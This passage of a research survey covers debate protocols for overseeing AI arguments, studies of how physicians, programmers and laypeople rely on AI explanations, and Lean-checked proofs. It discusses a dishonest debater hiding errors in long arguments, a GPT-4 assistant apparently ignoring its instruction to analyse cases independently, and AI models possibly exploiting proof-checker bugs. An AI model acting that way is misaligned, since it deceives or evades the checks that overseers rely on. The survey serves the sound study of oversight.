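The judge would have to check 900 steps of a 1,000-step argument to have a 90 percent chance of finding a single error. If she starts out thinking that the argument is equally likely to be flawless or to contain one error, checking 20 steps and finding no error raises her confidence that it is flawless from 50 percent to only 50.5 percent. Spot checks are useful when an argument fails only if many steps are false, but not when one false step invalidates it.

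Honest arguments have the same problem, since a dishonest opponent can also claim that there is an error somewhere. Some honest arguments in these tests contained about 30 claims when less than half of the structure was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of individual claims. If 30 independent claims each have a 99 percent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 74 percent.

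Barnes and Christiano give a simple example using RSA-2048, a huge number. A quick test shows that it has smaller factors but doesn't find them. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but a debater who could always tell which one could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool a judge, because the two sides' arguments look so different, but they saw no such difference in the physics debates.

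A specialist may be justifiably confident in a conclusion because she has seen thousands of cases, but unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Barnes and Christiano expect the same to be true of models that have learned from large amounts of data.

### Estimating where the error might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the honest side does not have to find the error. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim and labels its probability as too high or too low. They repeat this with the parts of the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

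Take an argument that depends on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and suppose that neither model knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true and give the whole argument no chance at all, since it knows that one part is false. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Its average gain is

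0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The same is true if the prover says the estimate is too high. The prover can gain only by knowing something that the estimates do not reflect. A separate reward at the start depends on how far the estimator agrees with the prover's overall answer, and here the prover gets none.

In the intermediate rounds, the protocol checks whether the estimates are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate. If the estimator gave a claim a 90 percent chance of being true but its estimates for the parts of that claim imply 50 percent, the prover can use the inconsistency to gain reward. The rewards grow from round to round, so the estimator cannot gain overall by lying early and telling the truth later.

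For a true argument to win, the prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the argument must be stable. This means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is fairly small.

The diagnosis based on a smooth surface and a clear skin scraping is very stable. Either finding was enough by itself, so the conclusion changes only if both are wrong, and ρ is 1. The deletion test missed these findings because they were redundant, but here the redundancy is an advantage. By contrast, if a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies have found effective. The conclusion that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are.

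The protocol rejects unstable arguments because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones, even though some of them, including many long mathematical proofs, are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to proof-checking software. False arguments lose on average whether or not they are stable, so the protocol tends to err by rejecting correct arguments rather than accepting false ones.

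The guarantee also assumes that people judge the final subclaims correctly. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so that number has to stay small. Training rewards correct answers on average, but the judge may still be wrong about a particular question. So far the result is theoretical, with no experiments on language models.

According to the July 2026 version of the paper, an earlier version had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three of the current co-authors found and fixed the error.

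### Recent tests of debate

The 2026 tests of debate used much shorter arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 non-experts in total. The debates concerned little-known facts about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three turns each, of at most 100 words per turn. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

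After reading a debate, people chose the correct statement 57.6 percent of the time, up from 41.3 percent. When a single adviser argued for one statement, which could be true or false, accuracy did not change statistically significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

Debate clearly helped, but random guessing would have given 50 percent accuracy, so more than half of the improvement from 41.3 percent could come from people giving up a false belief and guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but their statistical test does not support that claim (p = 1.0).

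Debate had mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation for such differences. In their tests on programming and logic problems, one model proposed a solution, another criticized or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate helped in three of five combinations of models, and in those the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less than it did without a critic.

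Five combinations are too few to establish a rule. The study also found that a single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In a clinic, having a second model criticize the first one's rationale would be much simpler than running a full debate, but it would help only if the critic was good enough and the dermatologist checked its objections.

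### Fields without answer keys

Kirchner and colleagues' training loop for school mathematics needs known correct answers to train the verifier and reward the prover, and the sneaky translator in the later version receives those answers directly. REMUL needs them for its separate accuracy training but not for its main reward. Debate can in principle work without them, since a person judges the final claim, but the recent tests used questions with known answers because researchers could not otherwise have measured whether debate worked.

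Some medical diagnoses can be confirmed. For example, a biopsy can settle whether a rash was granuloma annulare, so a developer could train a verifier on confirmed cases. But a correct diagnosis does not show that the reasoning behind it was good. In mathematics, a wrong calculation occasionally gives the right number, but a doctor is much more likely to diagnose a common condition correctly through a bad argument or luck.

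Another problem is that patients with different diseases can have identical records. The same three sentences about a smooth, ring-shaped rash can describe a woman with granuloma annulare and a woman with ringworm whose steroid cream has hidden the scale. If neither record mentions the cream, a verifier receives the same information about both patients. To be complete, it must accept a diagnosis of granuloma annulare for the first woman, and to be sound, it must reject that diagnosis for the second. No verifier can do both, and more biopsies would not solve this problem.

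The developer could require the record to include all current medication, which would fix this case but not cases where a different fact is missing. Or the model could state a probability instead of a diagnosis. The verifier would then have to check whether the evidence supports that probability, and a single biopsy cannot determine that.

Kirchner and colleagues hope that training models on many subjects with known answers would make them easier to check in subjects where the answers aren't known. They did not test this, and they used only one set of school problems. A developer could test it by training a model on cases of skin disease confirmed by biopsy, then timing dermatologists as they look for errors in its rationales about diseases left out of the training.

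## What experts do with AI reasoning when they read it

A doctor who reads an AI system's reasoning has to decide whether to keep her own diagnosis or take the system's. If the system is usually right, her average accuracy can rise even while she gets worse at catching its mistakes. Max Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed measuring appropriate reliance with two rates:

adoption = wrong first answers changed to the system's correct answer / all wrong first answers where the system was correct

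retention = correct first answers kept / all correct first answers where the system was wrong

A doctor who always follows the system scores 100 percent for adoption and zero for retention, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse. Researchers can calculate these rates only if they record what the doctor thought before she saw the advice.

### Radiologists with four kinds of support

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patient cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case consisted of a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

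The researchers randomly divided the radiologists into four groups. A control group of 24 had no AI support. The other three groups saw advice GPT-4 had generated from the same text and scans. One saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification, and the third saw a single diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale.

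| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no support, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 30 | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

The group that saw the rationale was also 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw only one diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than the group that saw a list of five. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the list of five, because radiologists who saw only one diagnosis rejected wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a full rationale.

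Some of the gain may come from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 patients when it wrote out its steps and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. That extra correct case could account for up to about 5 of the 7.2 points. In the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format (apparently just eight), accuracy was 94.0 percent with the rationale and 89.6 percent without it, not a significant difference. A different analysis of all the cases, adjusted for the correctness of the advice, still favored the rationale. A benefit from the reasoning itself is therefore plausible but not well established.

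The figures for wrong diagnoses also don't show which radiologists followed GPT-4 and which would have made the same mistake alone, because the radiologists gave no diagnosis before seeing GPT-4's. The groups did not face the same errors either, since GPT-4 was wrong about four patients in one format, five in another and seven in the third. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named diagnoses looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. That would explain the high figures for the list, but the figures would also be high if radiologists tend to misdiagnose those patients anyway.

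### Dermatologists with cited sources

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) did record physicians' first answers. The researchers built a system called CORA, which searches medical guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and cites the passages it used. They tested it on 46 physicians from 21 countries who treat skin conditions.

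Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. She first answered alone. She then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer. Finally, she kept or changed her own answer. She saw no chain of thought, so she had only the passages to judge CORA's answer by.

Physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones, which raised average accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent over 736 decisions. The adoption rate was 64.3 percent (110 of 171) and the retention rate was 64.6 percent (31 of 48).

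According to the published counts, the physicians also kept a wrong answer in 61 cases where CORA had the right one. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent, so the physicians would have done better on these questions by copying it every time. In the 44 decisions where both the physician and CORA were wrong at first, no physician went on to find the right answer, so the gain came entirely from adopting CORA's correct answers.

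The physicians' ratings of the passages went with large differences in both rates:

| Physician's view of the passages | Adopted CORA's correct answer | Kept own correct answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who believed that a passage supported CORA's answer were much more likely to accept good advice, and much less likely to resist bad advice, than those who didn't. They took CORA's answer in 77 percent of the cases where it would correct them, and gave up a right answer in 65 percent of the cases where CORA was wrong (15 of 23).

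It was still reasonable to take the passages seriously. Among the cases where either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both, CORA was right in 121 of 144 (84 percent) when the physician saw support and in 50 of 75 (67 percent) when she did not. Perceived support was a sign of a correct answer, although a weaker one than the physicians' behavior implied. When they saw no support, the physicians were arguably too stubborn, because CORA was still right twice as often as they were.

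Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. In the rash example, a textbook might correctly state that a smooth, ring-shaped rash suggests granuloma annulare. The dermatologist could confirm that the passage supports the diagnosis and still not think to ask about steroid cream.

The researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive passages at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already leaned towards that answer may have rated them as more supportive. The comparison of retention rates uses only 48 decisions, although the 57-point gap is large enough that the confidence intervals do not overlap. Some physicians might have corrected their first answer simply by thinking again, but the study had no group that reconsidered without CORA.

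CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an older open-weight model that a hospital can run on its own computers. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but physicians might not be any better at resisting the ones that remained, since those might come with equally relevant passages.

### A heatmap that showed the error

An earlier experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested whether clinicians notice when an explanation shows that a model is relying on the wrong information. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

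Each clinician saw two patients without AI support, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colored the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers had trained it to predict age and presented the result as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmap therefore highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

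Clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time without support. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. The difference of about 2 points between biased models with and without heatmaps was not significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

The heatmap seems to have been a fairly faithful explanation, because it showed that the model was using the patient's bones. But clinicians had to work out for themselves what a colored patch over the ribs meant. If the explanation had been "pneumonia is likely because the bones are thin", most of them would probably have rejected it at once.

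Heatmaps have added little in other studies too. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw an AI prediction. Adding a heatmap of the parts of the scan that influenced the prediction brought accuracy to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further gain.

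### Could the reader check it?

These results may differ because the explanations gave readers different things to check. A radiologist viewing a scan can look for the lesion that a rationale describes. The dermatology researchers told physicians not to consult other sources and withheld the titles of the cited ones, so the physicians could compare each passage with the answer but could not find out what had been left out. A heatmap contains no statement for the reader to check.

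Earlier research supports this interpretation. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book-length guide, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in their review *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help only to the extent that they enable verification. The guide also cites five experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people engaged more with the task when checking took less effort or the stakes were higher. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to confirm.

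However, the most direct test does not support this interpretation. If the rationale had helped radiologists check GPT-4's diagnoses, those who saw it should have rejected more of the wrong ones than colleagues who saw only a diagnosis, but they didn't. Each group had only four or five wrong diagnoses, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Experts can miss an AI's mistakes even when they can look at the evidence themselves. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it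 was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. All of them could see the image, but nothing in the bare suggestion made it easier to check.

The effort of checking may matter more than whether checking is possible. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared two tasks in which the reader has all the necessary information. One used visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern, and the other used verbal logic questions from the US law school admission test. The participants, who were not specialists, each solved ten problems, and the AI's answer was wrong on four.

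On the verbal questions, a written explanation raised accuracy from 48.5 to 72.5 percent. People followed more of the AI's correct answers (89.2 percent, up from 62.5) and also found the right solution more often when the AI was wrong (47.5 percent, up from 27.5). On the visual puzzles, explanations did not improve accuracy more than the answer alone did. People who saw them recovered from only 16.2 percent of the AI's errors, the lowest of any format, although the differences between formats were not significant.

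Comparing a sentence about an argument with the argument itself is easier than matching a sentence about rotating shapes to a grid of panels. This fits the idea that a useful explanation makes checking easier. But the experiments don't isolate that cause, because the two tasks used different AI models and one may have written better explanations. Even in the best condition, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

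Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately chose readers who could not easily check the answers. They showed high school graduates science and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1 that were wrong half of the time. Each of five groups of about 25 people saw the answers in a different form:

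| What the readers saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read raw reasoning traces accepted many more correct answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They told right from wrong as well as people who saw arguments for and against an answer. These results are more favorable to traces than the study's conclusion, which is that traces persuade without informing and that only the arguments for and against help people tell right from wrong. But people who read the traces still accepted more than half of the wrong answers,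 and the groups were small.

Even people who can't solve a problem may benefit from reading a solution, perhaps because they notice when it is muddled. Explanations tend to have a modest effect on the average reader. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, without measurably reducing people's willingness to override wrong advice.

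### Programmers, scientists and lawyers

Programmers can often check AI output completely, so they are a hard test for any theory based on what readers can verify. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw short programs with assertions that a language model had written, and decided whether each assertion was correct. An assertion is a line of code that reports an error if a stated condition does not hold.

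One program lists the numbers that appear in both of two lists, in order and without repeats. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it correctly returns a single 1. A wrong assertion for this program requires two 1s, because it does not remove the repeat from the first list. Participants could have found the mistake by trying this one example, but only 10 percent of those who saw the assertion judged it wrong. Of the participants who saw a correct assertion for the same program, 92 percent accepted it.

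Overall, participants recognized 74 percent of correct assertions and 49 percent of incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases. They took an average of 123 seconds to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to mistakenly accept one. More experienced programmers did no better.

The researchers also added plain-English comments to some of the assertions. Comments that described the assertion exactly brought no significant improvement, although participants spent longer on them. When comments left out one of the assertion's conditions, accuracy was 54.3 percent, compared with 62.7 percent without comments, while confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. Accuracy with these incomplete comments was significantly lower than with exact comments, but the difference from having no comments was not statistically significant.

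If a code comment accurately restates what the code does, a reader who trusts it still has to work out whether the code should do that. A rationale for a diagnosis has the same weakness if it only repeats the patient's symptoms next to the name of a disease.

Many programmers don't check AI-generated code this carefully at work. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people who develop software with AI, and only 25 percent reported reading every line of AI-generated code before running it. Nearly all had accepted code that they later found to contain a subtle bug, though those who read more carefully reported such bugs less often. About half of respondents with eight or more years of experience read every line, compared with around one in ten of the others. These habits are self-reported, but they suggest why experience could help at work and not in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, where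 everyone was explicitly asked to check.

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that 34 participants trusted an AI tool more when it gave fuller explanations. The experiment was not designed to test whether they noticed more of the tool's mistakes, so the extra trust may or may not have been justified.

There is less evidence about scientists. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 professional analysts who checked an AI system's data analyses. They began with the procedure the system had followed, and turned to the data once something looked wrong. A chain of thought would help them check the procedure, but if it made the procedure sound plausible, they could fail to look at the data.

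There is even less evidence on how lawyers decide. The studies surveyed in *From Process to Evidence* (2026) measure how often legal AI tools make mistakes, whether law professors prefer AI answers to human ones, and how well software detects faulty citations, but not when lawyers accept or reject a tool's advice. Some indirect evidence comes from a survey of law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026). Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own habit of checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for students who had never seen one. Seeing fabrications may have taught students to check, or students who check more may find more fabrications.

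### Correct diagnoses that never reach the answer

Experts who read only a model's final answer can also miss good ideas in its reasoning. *CLExEval* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 40 rare medical cases, each in five versions that ranged from the complete description to one without most of the important clues. Two language models wrote out their reasoning on each version and then gave a diagnosis. Two licensed physicians and two senior medical interns gave the results 5,600 scores for qualities such as accuracy, use of evidence and clarity.

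The researchers then used a program to search the models' written thinking for the correct diagnosis. It appeared in 68.6 percent of the 86 cases where GPT-4o-mini's final diagnosis was wrong, and in 44.0 percent of the 100 cases that HuatuoGPT, a smaller model specialized in medicine, got wrong.

Ajmal and colleagues interpret this as knowledge that the models had but failed to use. That may give the models too much credit. A model that lists six possible diseases and picks the wrong one would count as having had the right diagnosis if it was on the list, even if the model gave no reason to prefer it. The reader would not know which of the other five to take seriously. Both models were also small, and they wrote out their thinking because they were instructed to, rather than producing the long trace of a newer reasoning model.

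Still, a doctor who saw the list could order a test for a disease she had not considered. She would lose that chance if the product showed her a summary without the rejected diagnoses.

Clear writing did not help the panel's readers find the errors in these answers. On the versions with the fewest clues, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.88 out of 1 for communication but only 0.45 for diagnostic accuracy. Language models were more lenient than the panel. The researchers gave four of them 142 answers that the panel had failed, along with the correct diagnoses. The strictest model still passed 47.9 percent, and HuatuoGPT passed all 138 that it managed to score.

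### Making readers check

The simplest way to make a doctor think for herself is to have her answer before she sees the advice. In earlier experiments summarized in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, this reduced reliance on wrong advice but took more effort.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters when physicians consult an AI, using 70 physicians and a customized version of GPT-4. One group consulted the model from the start. Physicians in the other group answered first, using ordinary reference works, and then gave their answers to the model, which compared them with its own and commented on where they agreed and disagreed. Specialists graded the physicians' reasoning, diagnoses and proposed next steps without knowing who had written them.

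The physicians who answered first scored 75 percent before seeing the model's advice and 82 percent afterward. Those who consulted the model from the start scored 85 percent, which was not significantly different from 82 percent. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that started with the model scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points. Answering first therefore brought no visible benefit in this trial. But the researchers did not plant wrong advice, so the trial could not show whether answering first made physicians better at resisting the model's mistakes.

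The trial also exposed a problem with this design. The model had instructions to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but Everett and colleagues saw signs in the transcripts that it did not. The physician's answer could then influence the model in the same way as a referral letter. She would become more confident when the model agreed with her, even though its opinion was not independent of hers. A clinic can avoid this by running the model on the case before adding the physician's answer to the prompt, then comparing the two answers.

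A second approach is to ask readers to verify the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that some earlier studies found explanations with links to sources can help reduce overreliance on AI, although few people inspected the sources. The dermatology study required physicians to answer first, then judge every cited passage before giving a final answer. They still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when they thought a passage supported CORA's mistake. Asking whether a source supports the advice is evidently a poor test of that advice when the source is accurate but incomplete.

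Chanda and colleagues suggest that software should warn physicians when its search found only weak evidence, and should distinguish sources that establish an answer from those that are only on the same subject. Both ideas are sensible, but someone would have to show that the software can make this distinction reliably, since the physicians often could not.

Showing evidence against the advice is more promising, though the best results come from people unlike experts. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, readers who saw arguments for and against each answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. Among people who did not know how to solve a problem, accuracy was higher with both sides than with the answer alone (56.7 versus 46.7 percent), but among those who said they knew the solution immediately, it was lower (61.5 versus 80.0 percent). Few participants claimed to know a solution,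 so this reversal may be due to chance. If it is real, specialists could abandon correct judgements after reading counter-arguments that the software produces only because it must always give both sides.

The format of the counter-evidence matters too. The radiologists who saw five diagnoses got a reason to believe each alternative but no reason to doubt the first choice. A better display might name the strongest rival diagnosis and the finding that would distinguish it from the model's choice, such as fungus in a skin scraping.

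The programmers' methods suggest another kind of prompt. Kaufman and Murali asked ten more people to think aloud as they judged assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where participants judged an assertion wrong, they had tried a specific example that would make it fail, usually to confirm an existing suspicion. Software could prompt readers for such an example every time, before they have formed a suspicion, though none of these experiments tested this. For a rash, it might prompt the dermatologist to name a fact about the patient that would make granuloma annulare the wrong diagnosis. That could lead her to the steroid cream, which would not appear in the model's rationale or in an accurate textbook passage.

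## Machine-checked proofs and human understanding

Mathematicians can check work with less trust in its author than other experts need. Software can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language, so the result doesn't depend on whether the author was careful, honest or human. In November 2026, mathematicians certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, the day after its release, before anyone had published a complete explanation that people could read.

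### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof is one checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. This takes too many steps to do by hand, so mathematicians use programs called proof assistants. The most popular is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. More than 700 people have contributed to its shared library, Mathlib, and a new proof can cite any of the library's nearly 300,000 theorems.

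A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. Here is a crude version of the argument about the ring-shaped rash:

```
theorem not_ringworm (Ringworm Scaly : Prop)
    (h1 : Ringworm → Scaly) (h2 : ¬ Scaly) : ¬ Ringworm :=
  fun r => h2 (h1 r)
```

Everything before the sign `:=` is the statement. It has two premises: ringworm is always scaly (`h1`), and this rash is not scaly (`h2`). The conclusion is that the rash is not ringworm. The last line is the proof term, an expression that builds the conclusion from the premises. In Lean, "not ringworm" means that a proof of ringworm would lead to a contradiction, so the term begins by supposing that there is such a proof, `r`:

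1. `h1` turns `r` into a proof that the rash is scaly.
2. `h2` turns a proof that the rash is scaly into a contradiction.
3. The whole expression therefore turns any proof of ringworm into a contradiction, as the statement requires.

The kernel, a small program at the center of Lean, computes what each part of the term proves and compares the result with the statement. If the last line used `h2 r` instead, Lean would reject it, because `h2` requires a proof that the rash is scaly and `r` proves something else. The kernel can check this without any information about skin diseases or number theory, which makes it an extreme case of the weak verifier in prover-verifier training.

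The patient with the steroid cream showed that the first premise of this proof is false. Lean still accepts the proof because its kernel checks only that the conclusion follows from the premises. Pure mathematics largely avoids this problem because its theorems depend on definitions and a few agreed axioms.

### Does the statement say what people meant?

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard sets out four questions to answer before trusting a Lean proof, especially one that an AI system wrote:

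1. Does the formal statement match the theorem as mathematicians understand it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three, though it can take a large machine. Buzzard's ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the company had to lend him one with 96 cores.

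A person who knows the subject has to check that a formal statement says what it is meant to say. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. It looks right, but it is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will still accept a proof of it.

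OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, some with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers announced a proof of a conjecture in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than that, but a reader who saw that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code proved the main theorem.

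Sometimes even the statement of a theorem is too long to check quickly. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the proof, which dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Experts had relied on those arguments for decades, so finding the errors is a strong case for machine checking.

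But Axiom's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases that belong to no larger family. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked these carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that they are right. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the theorem's list, so the theorem would be false and should have no proof. This reasoning is good, but it doesn't cover a definition that accidentally lets in extra groups. The list would then be too long, and the theorem would be weaker but still provable.

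### A checked theorem with an unchecked explanation

The written argument accompanying a formal proof may be wrong even when the formal statement is right and the kernel accepts the proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the polynomial is 1, but this product is −1. When asked to put the argument into Lean, the model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was sound.

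Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in research. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean result needs five and derives its bound in a different way. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code cannot show that the paper is right, though they don't claim that it is wrong.

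The problem of faithfulness arises again here. The Lean proof establishes the theorem and the paper explains it to people, but nothing guarantees that the two match. The theorem holds even if the paper misdescribes the proof, but a mathematician who uses the four-derivative estimate in her own work needs that estimate to be true.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result is about handling every possible ambiguous text, so people can still compare one paper with its code, as the three of them did.

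### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* says in words that every zero of the function has real part 1/2, except the "trivial" zeros at the negative even integers.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The release consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note that did not contain the argument. He had tried to produce a written version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

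The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof against Buzzard's four questions. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code exactly matched Mathlib's statement. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the export.

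The extra checkers were a precaution against bugs in the kernel. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that such bugs had been rare for years, but AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. Still, he wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound. A bogus proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to pass con-leche as well as the other checkers.

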